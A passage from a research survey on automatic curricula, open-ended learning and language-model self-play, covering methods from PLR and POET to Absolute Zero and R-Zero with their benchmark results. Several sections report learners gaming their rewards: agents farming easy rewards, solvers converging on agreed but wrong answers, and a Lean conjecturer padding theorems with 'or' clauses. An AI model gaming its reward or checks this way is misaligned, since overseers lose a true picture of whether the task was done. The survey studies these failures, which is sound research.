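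Only learning progress selects maze B. But it gives maze A a zero whether that maze is impossible or just difficult, so the teacher won't select it until the student solves it by luck. No score in the table is reliable for all four tasks.

### Where new levels come from

A scoring rule can only choose among levels that have already been generated. Random generation works when the space of levels is small. As the number of level parameters grows and the student improves, fewer random levels are both solvable and hard enough to be useful.

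*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) introduced ACCEL, an algorithm that makes new training levels by editing ones that have already proved useful. In mazes, it starts with empty rooms. After the student trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal. It then tests the student on the edited level, without further training, and stores the level if its estimated regret is high. Over many rounds, the empty rooms turn into complicated mazes.

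Editing relies on similar levels having similar regret. They often do, but a single block in front of the goal can make a useful maze impossible to solve, so the algorithm tests each edited level before using it. ACCEL also estimates regret with positive value loss, so bad value predictions can make its estimates wrong too.

A third approach, used in PAIRED, trains a teacher network to design levels for the student. This is hard because the teacher has to place dozens of objects before it gets any feedback on the level. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) also gives the teacher the student's scores on a fixed set of test levels. The teacher's reward is the total improvement in those scores, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. Each of the teacher's decisions requires a whole period of student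 training, so the method also trains a model to simulate how students respond and uses its output as additional training data for the teacher.

### A language model's sense of what is interesting

A system that chooses tasks using a good measure of learning progress can still waste time on trivial variations. An agent in a kitchen, for example, could keep learning slightly different arrangements of the cutlery forever. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that formulas for novelty or interest tend to fail because agents find trivial ways to score well on them. They instead used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, reasoning that it has learned from people's writing about what they find interesting or boring.

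One experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. The language model GPT-3 was given a list of the tasks the agent already did well and predicted which others people would find interesting. The teacher weighted tasks by learning progress, then multiplied the weight of any task GPT-3 predicted to be boring by 0.001. This worked better than using learning progress alone. But the researchers had picked the 15 worthwhile tasks themselves and made the boring ones by repeating them, so GPT-3 only had to match their judgment of which variations were trivial.

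### Language models that write the environment

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to invent training tasks. The model receives examples of tasks that the system has learned or failed to learn, and describes a new one. It then writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and a separate test of success. For a task such as running forward, the reward might depend on speed, while the success test checks whether the robot got far enough. In a second query, the model compares the task with similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interesting. If a robot fails to learn a task, the model can revise the code a limited number of times.

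In one run, simulated robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6. After they had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned that too. When a robot failed an obstacle course, the model wrote one with fewer obstacles. The success tests matched the judgements of 50 human participants only 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each task and did not test them on other tasks, so their results are about inventing tasks rather than adapting to new ones.

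Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, used generated code to train a single agent for a fixed target, the game Craftax. Players of Craftax gather materials, make tools and fight their way down through dungeons. The system repeats four steps:

1. It picks a "parent" level that the agent solves at least half the time, favouring high learnability scores. If the parent already has offspring, the agent must be failing more than three-quarters of its attempts at each of them.
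2. A language model reads a description of the parent, along with the agent's success rates there and in the full game, and describes a new level.
3. The model writes the code, which can change the starting conditions, the goal and rules such as how much damage an enemy does.
4. A short trial run removes code that crashes.

The agent spends 20% of its practice on the full game and the rest on new and stored levels. One early level supplied workstations and nearby materials for making iron armour. Once the agent did well there, the model wrote a harder version without that help.

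On 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds, the agent's average return was 48.55. The next best score, 41.59, came from the same kind of agent trained on the ordinary game without a curriculum. PLR, Sampling for Learnability and domain randomisation therefore did not improve on ordinary training here. The new agent made iron armour in 47% of games, against 15% for the best alternative. It defeated two late enemies, the gnome warrior and the gnome archer, in 15% and 11% of games, while the other agents never defeated either. The test worlds had new terrain but the same rules, so these results show immediate adaptation within one game.

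The rival curricula could vary only the terrain, which may explain much of the gap. When Mitsides and colleagues let the language model choose goals but not change starting conditions or rules, the return fell to 42.82. When the model could write code but had no information about the parent level and the agent's performance, its levels produced a return of only 41.12. Choosing parent levels at random gave a return of 46.44, but the agent then almost never defeated the two late enemies.

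### What people still specify

Each method automates the order of tasks. The table shows who or what makes three of the other decisions.

| Method | Space of tasks | Reward within a task | Rule for choosing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Parameters and ranges set by designers | Designers | Random choice |
| PAIRED | Parameters set by designers | Designers | Regret, from two students |
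| PLR | A random generator built by designers | Designers | Usually positive value loss |
| ACCEL | Parameters, starting levels and permitted edits set by designers | Designers | Positive value loss |
| OMNI, in Crafter | A list of tasks written by designers | Designers | Learning progress and a language model's judgement |
| OMNI-EPIC | Code for one physics simulator, starting from three example tasks | Language model | Language model's judgement |
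| Dreaming in Code | Code for the Craftax engine | The game's rewards, plus a bonus designed by the researchers | Learnability and a language model following written instructions |

Designers often supply part of the task order as well. Liu and Chen point out in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that many automatic curricula use a progression from easy to hard that already exists in the space of tasks. For example, ACCEL starts with empty rooms, and adding blocks to them tends to make them harder.

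Even when a language model chooses the goal, the reward must be set carefully. Craftax rewards agents for simple achievements such as eating and gathering materials. According to Mitsides and colleagues, an agent will collect these rewards and ignore a level's intended goal unless reaching that goal gives a larger reward. The teacher then can't distinguish levels that are too hard from levels the agent isn't attempting. They therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice the agent's current average return in the full game.

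Systems that use language models also get their standard for what is interesting from people, though mostly from the many writers of the training text rather than from the designers. Faldor and colleagues could not find their system's environments online, but they can't rule out that it reproduces similar ones from its training data. They think its judgement could extend beyond human examples as its archive of discoveries grows, but they have not tested this. The same doubt applies to language models that set their own problems.

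## Do agents with automatic curricula adapt better than agents with hand-designed ones?

Automatic curricula usually produce more adaptable agents than random sampling of the same tasks, but it is much less clear that they beat hand-designed curricula. In the most direct comparison, which researchers ran on simulated four-legged robots in October 2026, a hand-written rule did slightly better than the automatic curricula.

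A hand-designed curriculum can be either a fixed sequence of tasks written by an engineer or a simple rule, also written by an engineer, that gives the learner harder tasks when it succeeds. The second kind is also automatic because the learner's results determine the order of tasks, although a person chose the rule and the scale of difficulty.

### POET and the courses it invented

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built an algorithm that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training neural networks to cross them. Lehman and Stanley, who had introduced novelty search, both worked on it. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network, and maintains a list of courses, each with its own network. It repeats three operations:

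1. Make altered copies of courses on which the walker already scores at least 200, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps. Keep a new course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and favour courses unlike earlier ones.
2. Train each network further on its own course.
3. Try networks on each other's courses, and replace a network wherever another one does better.

The third operation protects stepping stones, much as MAP-Elites does. In one run, a walker on flat ground had settled into a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

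Wang and colleagues checked whether simpler methods could solve the courses POET had invented and solved, where solving a course meant reaching the far end with a score of at least 230. They first trained new networks directly on five of the courses, with five attempts at each, and the best score was 39.6. The reward was deceptive, in Lehman and Stanley's terms. The walkers learned to stop in front of a large obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still.

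The researchers then tried a hand-made curriculum. It began with flat ground and raised the obstacles in small steps towards those of the target course, moving to the next step whenever the walker scored 200. The walker got as much training as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors. Walkers trained this way often solved targets that exceeded one of three difficulty thresholds, but failed on those that exceeded two or three.

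This experiment shows the weakness of following a single path to each target, but an engineer might have designed a better path. Someone who saw the walker crouching could have added a lesson on standing up. The choice of targets favoured POET, since it had already solved all of them. POET can't guarantee reaching a course chosen in advance. The hand-made curriculum's budget also didn't include POET's work on branches that led elsewhere. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original algorithm had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

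The comparison also scored walkers on courses they had trained on, so it measured how well they learned difficult tasks, not how well they adapted to new ones.

### One agent for many games

POET trains a separate specialist for each course. For *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind built a simulated 3D world called XLand to train one agent that could handle many tasks. Each task combines a game, a landscape and any other players. The goal might be to stand near a purple cube or, in hide and seek, to see an opponent while staying out of its sight. The agent receives a description of the goal and sees the world from its own position.

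An algorithm generated tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the current agent. Training ran for five generations, each building on the one before, and agents in the last generation encountered 3.4 million different tasks. DeepMind then tested them on games and landscapes excluded from training, including hand-designed versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), the agents earned some reward in every computer-generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for people. This is a low bar, because a single step of reward was enough to count. The researchers conclude only that the results "hint" at the possibility of training general abilities without human demonstrations.

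XLand agents could also adapt to a complex new task after 30 minutes of further training, while agents that started from scratch could not learn such tasks. This is evidence that broad training helps, but not that choosing the tasks automatically helped, because the agents that started from scratch had no broad training of any kind.

### AdA and adaptation within minutes

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) compared ways of choosing training tasks. They trained an agent called AdA in a new version of XLand with rules about how objects combine. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube that come near each other might be replaced by a purple cube. The agent often can't see the rules, and some combinations destroy objects it needs.

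AdA gets several tries of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The landscape resets between tries but AdA's memory doesn't, so it can discover a useful combination on one try and repeat it faster on the next. The network's weights don't change during testing, so this is few-shot adaptation. Bauer and colleagues estimate that the rules allow more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and they drew a training pool of 25 billion. AdA scored higher with more tries on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks.

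The researchers also compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA's median score rose at least as quickly as the humans' did, especially over the first few tries. The study is better evidence about how fast each improved than about which was more skilled, because scores were relative to what a version of AdA achieved after extra training on the same tasks, and some players complained of lag.

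AdA failed at a few tasks that people could solve. In one, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never arises in XLand. Some human demonstrations helped AdA considerably, but they could not make up for the limits of its training tasks.

Bauer and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training tasks from the same pool. The first chose tasks at random. The second compared the agent's results on each task with those of a policy that did nothing, and used the comparison to decide whether to train on it. The third was a version of PLR, which favours tasks with high estimated regret. Both automatic methods did much better than random sampling, on the first try and on later ones, and PLR did best when agents had many tries. Each result comes from one training run, because the researchers had seen little variation between runs. They did not test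 a curriculum ordered by hand.

The variety of tasks also mattered. Bauer and colleagues kept the curriculum method the same and reduced the pool from 25 billion tasks to 200 million. Agents trained on the larger pool got higher scores on held-out tasks, and the larger of two networks gained more from it. Even with the curriculum and varied tasks, a simple recurrent network without the attention mechanism that lets AdA look back over its earlier experience failed to adapt.

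Hughes, who helped lead the AdA project, and colleagues estimate that the novelty of AdA's abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so by their definition AdA is open-ended only up to that point. They attribute the levelling off to the limited richness of the task space and the size of the network. An agent can run out of new things to learn even with 25 billion tasks if they all combine the same few shapes, colours and relations.

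### Fourteen curricula on five robots

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared automatic curricula with the hand-designed one that is standard in training legged robots. They tested fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, running each combination five times, for a total of 350 runs. For each robot, every curriculum trained the same kind of network with the same learning algorithm for the same number of environment steps, which was 300 million for one robot and a billion for each of the others. PAIRED and its variants also trained a second student, whose steps did not count towards these totals.

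Eight numbers define each piece of terrain, including its slope and the size of its stairs, gaps and blocks. The controller can't see the ground. An attempt succeeds if the robot never falls and finishes at least a set distance from where it started.

Gilewicz and colleagues tested every robot on random terrain at quarter, half and full difficulty. They also built a held-out test set of stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks in arrangements that no curriculum used for training. Five robots and four test sets made 20 comparisons. In each, the "top group" was the curriculum with the best average and any others that were not significantly worse.

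The table shows nine of the fourteen curricula; the other five are variants of ACCEL and PAIRED. The percentages are success rates for two of the robots, Unitree's Go1 and Google's Barkour. "Random" means random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty.

| Curriculum | Top groups (of 20) | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: random terrain at full difficulty | 0 | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
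| Easy: random terrain at a tenth of full difficulty | 4 | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Mixed: random terrain at random difficulty | 7 | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Hand-designed terrain curriculum | 13 | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| PLR | 0 | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| PLR with learnability scores | 5 | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 11 | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
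| ACCEL with learning progress | 7 | 64.0% | 40.4% | 59.0% | 30.1% |
| PAIRED | 1 | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

The terrain curriculum reached the top group most often, and ACCEL came second. No curriculum was in the top group everywhere, and the results depended heavily on the robot. On Boston Dynamics' Spot, all fourteen curricula were within 3.8 percentage points of each other on the easiest random terrain. A variant of PAIRED that led every test on Spot almost never succeeded on the Go2 robot.

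Success on random terrain was also a poor predictor of adaptation. On three of the five robots, the curriculum that did best on the easiest random terrain did not do best on the held-out terrain. On Go1, ACCEL with learning progress did best on random terrain but was 5.4 points behind the terrain curriculum on held-out terrain.

These counts are a rough measure. With only five runs per combination, a method whose results vary widely can stay in the top group because the statistical test can't establish that it is worse. The researchers did not correct for the large number of comparisons. On Go1 and Barkour, performance was still improving when training stopped, so longer runs could change the order. Scores near 64% on Go1 are better than they look because the test commands include turns, so even a robot that followed them perfectly would travel far enough only about 70% of the time.

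### Separating an easy start from a good choice

If ACCEL beats random sampling at full difficulty, the cause could be its easy starting levels or its later choices of level. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore included the easy and mixed conditions as controls, neither of which keeps a record of useful levels or responds to the robot's progress.

On random terrain, most of the gain comes from the easy start. Go1 succeeded 34.9% of the time after training at full difficulty, 61.6% after training only on easy terrain, and 53.7% after training with ACCEL, which gets its new levels from the same easy generator. Full-difficulty terrain is mostly too hard to learn from. Even when Gilewicz and colleagues tested Go1 at full difficulty, it succeeded 19.1% of the time after training with the terrain curriculum and 3.9% after training only at full difficulty.

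Robots trained in the easy condition adapted less well. On Go1's held-out terrain, they succeeded 38.6% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the mixed condition and 45.1% for ACCEL. ACCEL also had a higher average than the mixed condition on the held-out terrain of every robot except W01-TEK. Mixing difficulties at random therefore accounts for much of ACCEL's advantage over uniform sampling, but ACCEL's scoring and editing seem to help further on most robots.

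Comparing PLR with uniform sampling isolates the effect of choosing levels, because both draw new levels from the same full-difficulty generator. At a quarter of full difficulty, PLR raised success by 11 points on Go1 and 12.6 on Barkour, but did not improve it on the other three robots. Selecting the best levels from a set that was mostly too hard helped less than generating easier levels.

### A hand-written rule that responds to success

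The terrain curriculum comes from Rudin and colleagues (2021). In Gilewicz and colleagues' version, each group of 32 simulated robots keeps one piece of terrain throughout training, at one of eleven difficulty settings. A group moves up a setting when at least half its robots succeed, and down when they travel, on average, less than half the distance they were told to. A group that passes the hardest setting goes to a random one.

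People set the thresholds and decided what makes terrain harder, but the robots' results determine what they practise next. The success of this curriculum therefore doesn't support using a fixed sequence of lessons, and none of the fourteen curricula used one. The hand-designed curriculum that POET was compared with also moved on only after the walker succeeded.

Unlike the terrain curriculum, the mixed condition ignores the robots' results, so comparing the two gives a rough measure of how much responding to those results helps. On held-out terrain, the terrain curriculum was clearly ahead on two of the five robots, by 8.6 points on Barkour and 3.3 on Go1. It led by less than half a point on each of the other three.

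For the terrain curriculum, engineers can order the versions of each terrain type by difficulty because they already know that higher stairs and wider gaps are harder. In XLand, it is less obvious which of two games with hidden rules is harder, so a method that estimates difficulty from the agent's own results may be more useful.

### When the learner stops learning

A curriculum can offer suitable tasks to a network that can no longer learn much from them, a problem called loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses skills it once had. A network that has lost plasticity may still perform its old tasks well, but it learns new ones more slowly than a newly initialized network would, or not at all.

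One possible cause is that the network's weights grow during training. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but changes a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. Another is that the network's representations become too similar. If the network represents a ledge and a gap in almost the same way, it will have trouble learning different responses to them.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues looked for these signs in Kinetix, whose tasks involve simulated shapes, joints and thrusters. They trained agents with PLR for two billion steps at three levels of complexity. At the most complex level, the network's weights grew most, its representations lost variety most sharply, and the agents performed worst. The network's predictions of future reward also became less reliable, which can make PLR choose worse tasks.

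The researchers then changed the part of the network that predicts reward in two ways. They capped the size of its weights after every update and had it predict probabilities for a set of value ranges instead of a single number. They kept PLR's rule for choosing tasks and the amount of experience the same. The stabilised agents performed better in training and solved more of the human-designed held-out tasks on the first attempt. The changes also improved training with ACCEL and with learnability scores.

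The gap widened when Obando-Ceron and colleagues extended one experiment from two billion to five billion steps, with the ordinary agent's return declining and the stabilised agent's still rising. In another test, they trained agents on simple tasks, then more complex ones, then simple ones again. The stabilised agent kept more of its skill on the complex tasks, which could reflect less forgetting, better plasticity or both.

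The study doesn't show that automatic curricula cause the damage. Stabilising the network also helped agents that trained on random tasks, so at least part of the problem affects reinforcement learning in general. It is also unclear whether performance suffers because the representations lose variety. At the two simpler levels, the stabilised agents ended training with less varied representations by one measure, yet performed better. All the evidence comes from one set of tasks and one learning algorithm.

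Even so, the result complicates comparisons between curricula. If two agents reach different scores, one may have practised better tasks, or its network may have remained more trainable. The same doubt applies to AdA. Bauer and colleagues found that a new network that first learned from a partly trained one did better than the old network with further training, even when they counted the experience of both. They suspect that the old network had formed poor representations early in training. A similar problem could explain some of AdA's levelling-off, in addition to the limits that Hughes and colleagues describe.

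### Variety, difficulty and choice

The AdA experiment is the clearest evidence that task variety helps, because Bauer and colleagues enlarged the task pool and kept the method of choosing tasks the same. The robot benchmark shows that results depend heavily on task difficulty, but it does not isolate the effect of task order, since the easy and mixed conditions have no planned order. To test order alone, researchers could record every level that the terrain curriculum gives one robot, then train another robot on the same levels in shuffled order. None of the POET, AdA or robot experiments includes this comparison.

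Letting an algorithm choose tasks based on the agent's results clearly improved AdA, and one such algorithm, PLR, improved two of the five robots. But both were compared with uniform sampling, which a person can often improve on with a few easy levels or a simple promotion rule. The researchers attribute POET's gain to following many branches at once and moving skills between them, which neither PLR nor the terrain curriculum does. A fair test would compare POET with a well-designed set of hand-made branches given the same total computation.

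### New tasks from familiar worlds

All these tests use kinds of environment that people designed. XLand's held-out games use the same sort of objects and goals as its training games. The robots' held-out terrain has new shapes and some larger obstacles, but the designers had also put stairs, slopes and blocks in the training levels. People made the Kinetix test tasks from the same set of parts as the training tasks. All the experiments took place in simulation.

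Some test environments were designed independently of the algorithms they test. Samvelyan trained driving agents with an automatic curriculum, then tested them on Formula 1 tracks. But the agents still drove on simulated roads, as they had in training. These studies therefore provide evidence that agents can adapt to new arrangements of familiar elements, but very little evidence about how they handle unfamiliar elements or different kinds of rules. AdA's failure at the tool task suggests that an agent can struggle even within the space its designers built, when a task requires something that its training rarely included.

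## Can a language model improve on tasks it writes for itself?

AdA eventually had little new to learn from XLand's tasks. A language model could have a far larger supply of tasks because it can write any that fit into text or computer code, but checking its answers is difficult. XLand's simulator detects whether an agent has reached its goal, whereas a model that writes both a question and its answer may train on its own mistakes.

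### A model that sets and solves its own puzzles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave one language model two roles. As the proposer it writes programming puzzles, and as the solver it tries to answer them. Each puzzle has three parts: a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write the program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs. Each round of training works as follows:

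1. The proposer sees a few of its earlier puzzles, with an instruction to write a different one.
2. A Python interpreter runs the new program. The system discards the puzzle if the program crashes, uses certain risky software packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the interpreter's result completes the puzzle and provides the correct answer.
3. The solver attempts the puzzle several times, and the interpreter checks its answers. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1.
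4. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate p. It is 0 if p is 0 or 1, and 1 − p otherwise.
5. Training updates the model on both rewards.

This reward is highest for puzzles that the solver almost never solves. It is 0.875 for one success in eight attempts and 0.5 for four. The learnability score, by contrast, peaks at a 50% success rate.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. But they began with Qwen2.5-7B and a version specialised for coding, both already trained on large amounts of human text and code. The "zero data" in the paper's full title therefore refers only to the reinforcement learning that followed.

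Self-play raised the coding version's average on nine coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of this size and type, which had trained on 57,000 human-chosen maths problems, scored 48.6. The self-play model's maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Models trained on human-chosen coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in maths.

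The original model's human training text already included plenty of mathematics, so this may not show immediate adaptation to a different kind of task. Self-written puzzles also weren't always better than human-chosen problems. They raised Llama 3.1-8B's average from 16.0 to 19.2, while the human-chosen problems raised it to 20.5.

### Using agreement to mark answers

Few subjects have anything like a Python interpreter to settle what is correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a majority vote. They train two copies of a model separately. One, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is

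1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The Solver trains only on questions for which three to seven of the ten answers match.

Suppose six of the ten answers are 12 and the other four are 15. Then p̂ is 0.6, the reward before any penalty is 0.8, and the question passes the filter. If the right answer is 15, the Solver will still train towards 12.

Three rounds of this raised the maths average of Qwen3-4B-Base by about 6.5 points. The filter mattered most on tests of general reasoning, where the model scored 26.3 before training, 31.2 after training with the filter and 26.7 after training without it. The models eventually got worse with more rounds. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes an attempt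 to make the training more stable by showing the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixing human questions into the Solver's training.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's answers as hints instead of targets. One of Google's Gemma 4 models receives a topic, such as "Abstract Algebra", and writes a question, some reasoning and an answer. The system keeps the question only if the model reaches the same answer when it solves it from scratch, and again when it solves a paraphrase. It then drops questions that the model already answers consistently.

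Training uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student replies to the question without access to the prepared answer. The teacher has access to that answer and calculates the probability of each possible next word at every point in the student's reply. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

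The table gives average benchmark scores for two Gemma 4 models, with and without "thinking" (writing out reasoning before answering). The last column gives scores after the same kind of training with human-written questions and solutions. Sick and colleagues wrote their own version of R-Zero for the comparison.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | On-policy self-training | Human questions and solutions |
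|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, no thinking | 38.3 | 41.8 | 45.6 | 46.6 |
| E2B, thinking | 58.4 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 62.8 |
| E4B, no thinking | 46.1 | 47.0 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| E4B, thinking | 71.3 | 72.9 | 76.0 | 75.3 |

Without thinking, self-training recovered 88% of the gain from human solutions on the smaller model and about 74% on the larger one. With thinking, it did slightly better than the human solutions on both models.

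Much of the gain seems to come from knowledge the models already had. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, self-training raised the smaller model's score from 37.5 to 47.7 without thinking, but only from 69.9 to 71.1 with it. The large improvement therefore came where the model had been unable to use what it knew. Sick and colleagues accept that their method can only amplify existing knowledge.

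The researchers also chose the topics to match the benchmarks, using the benchmarks' own category labels where these existed. When they trained the smaller model on topics from three benchmarks at once, its average score on four other tests rose by only 0.8 points, and its score on one of them, a competition mathematics test, fell from 56.5 to 51.6.

Using answers as hints makes the method tolerant of errors, because the teacher can sometimes reason to a correct answer despite a wrong hint. With both filters off and three-quarters of the prepared answers replaced with wrong ones, the smaller model still improved on MMLU, to 40.8. A model trained to imitate the same answers learned their errors too and fell to 33.1.

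### What happens without a data gate

A data gate determines which self-generated tasks enter the training set. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the gate matters in a loop like Absolute Zero's. A single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs. The gate admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

Pu and colleagues switched the gate on and off and also varied what each reward depended on. A "grounded" reward uses the interpreter's output, while an "intrinsic" reward uses only what the model produces. The solver's intrinsic reward is the share of its 16 answers that agree with one another. The proposer's intrinsic reward is the solver's failure rate, measured against the output the proposer predicted.

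They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number, and the model had never seen the language in its earlier training. Before self-play, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the toy language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
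| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, the model learned Python under all three combinations of rewards, including the one that didn't use the interpreter to mark answers. Even in that case, the interpreter determined which programs the model could train on.

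With the gate off, every Python run collapsed, even when the interpreter marked the answers. The proposer drifted towards programs whose output depends on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python stores some items. The correct answer to such a program is partly a matter of chance, so the solver learns little from being marked against it.

In the toy language, which rules out that kind of ambiguity, the solvers with grounded rewards stayed near their starting level, and only those rewarded for agreement got clearly worse. Each run was tested on just 150 expressions, so the gap between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it is too small to mean anything.

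### How agreement drifts away from correctness

Suppose the correct output of a program is 12. Of the solver's 16 answers, seven are 10, six are 12, and the other three are all different from one another. The intrinsic reward is 7/16, or 0.44, for each answer of 10, 0.38 for each 12, and 0.06 for each of the others. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely, so it favors the incorrect answer, 10, the most.

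After more updates, all 16 answers may be 10. Each then receives the full reward of 1, although all of them are wrong. Because the rewards are equal, training no longer favours any answer and does not move the solver back towards 12.

Pu and colleagues tracked this drift by subtracting the solver's accuracy from its reward. In Python, the difference reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 training steps without the gate. With the gate and both rewards intrinsic, it stayed near zero. The majority answer can also be wrong on a valid program, but they argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs. Bad tasks therefore earn high rewards and have more influence on training.

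In Python, when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself and there was no gate, the run that grounded only the proposer's reward collapsed faster than the run with an intrinsic proposer reward. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, and that the solver learns to agree with itself more quickly on these. The effect may not be general, since in the toy language the run with the grounded proposer ended with the higher score, 0.38 against 0.18.

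### Loosening the gate

The researchers then kept both rewards intrinsic and admitted each failing program with a probability ε that ranged from 0 (a strict gate) to 1 (no gate).

At ε = 0.05, the difference between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but the score on the Python prediction test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. The test score was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20, then dropped to 0.004 at ε = 0.40. The test score alone would have given little warning of this drop, although the problem was visible in the training data from the start.

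A broader mix of tests showed the harm even later. At ε = 0.40 the average on these tests was 0.329, compared with 0.619 with a strict gate, so almost all the benefit of training had gone. The model might still have seemed unharmed, because its average was slightly above the untrained model's 0.313.

Loosening the gate later in training did not help either. One run used a strict gate for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failing programs. By step 500 it scored 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept the strict gate throughout.

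A strict gate prevented collapse but did not keep the model learning. In the run with grounded rewards, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps, slowed as it revisited old tasks, and stopped improving after about 440. When both rewards were intrinsic, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs late in the run entered the training set. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

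### Valid tasks can still be useless

A gate can keep out broken tasks without ensuring that the rest teach anything. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found this in formal mathematics, where the proof checker Lean verifies every step of a proof. They took 3,323 theorems and a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in Lean, and gave it three roles:

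- The Conjecturer sees a theorem that the system hasn't yet proved and writes an easier, related one.
- The Solver tries to prove both, with eight attempts at each.
- The Guide scores the new theorem for relevance to the original and for clarity.

The Conjecturer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. The difficulty score is zero for theorems the Solver never proves and for the easiest 30% of the batch. For the rest it is 1 − s, where s is the Solver's success rate.

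When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer produced theorems of suitable difficulty but little value by stringing conditions together with "or" in their conclusions. More than 80% of its theorems eventually had such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The Solver had more provable theorems to train on but made less progress on the original theorems.

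The Guide's measured benefit was small. From fitted curves, the researchers estimated that the system would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. That is a difference of 1.6 points, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Showing the Conjecturer the unproved theorems mattered more. With neither the theorems nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original set. Stopping the Conjecturer's training also hurt performance, because the Solver soon mastered everything the Conjecturer wrote.

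After 6.3 million attempts, the full system had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model did in four tries per theorem. The result is striking for practice on assigned problems, but it doesn't test adaptation, because the small model had trained on those same theorems for many rounds.

Bailey and colleagues also revised the Guide's instructions by hand after a long trial, to penalize faults they saw in the theorems it produced. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise needed a human standard for useful tasks. Their model writes planning problems, and outside software checks that each has an optimal solution. They added a hand-designed score for features such as how many variables the constraints share, and results got worse when they replaced it with a pass-or-fail reward.

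### Starting without any human text

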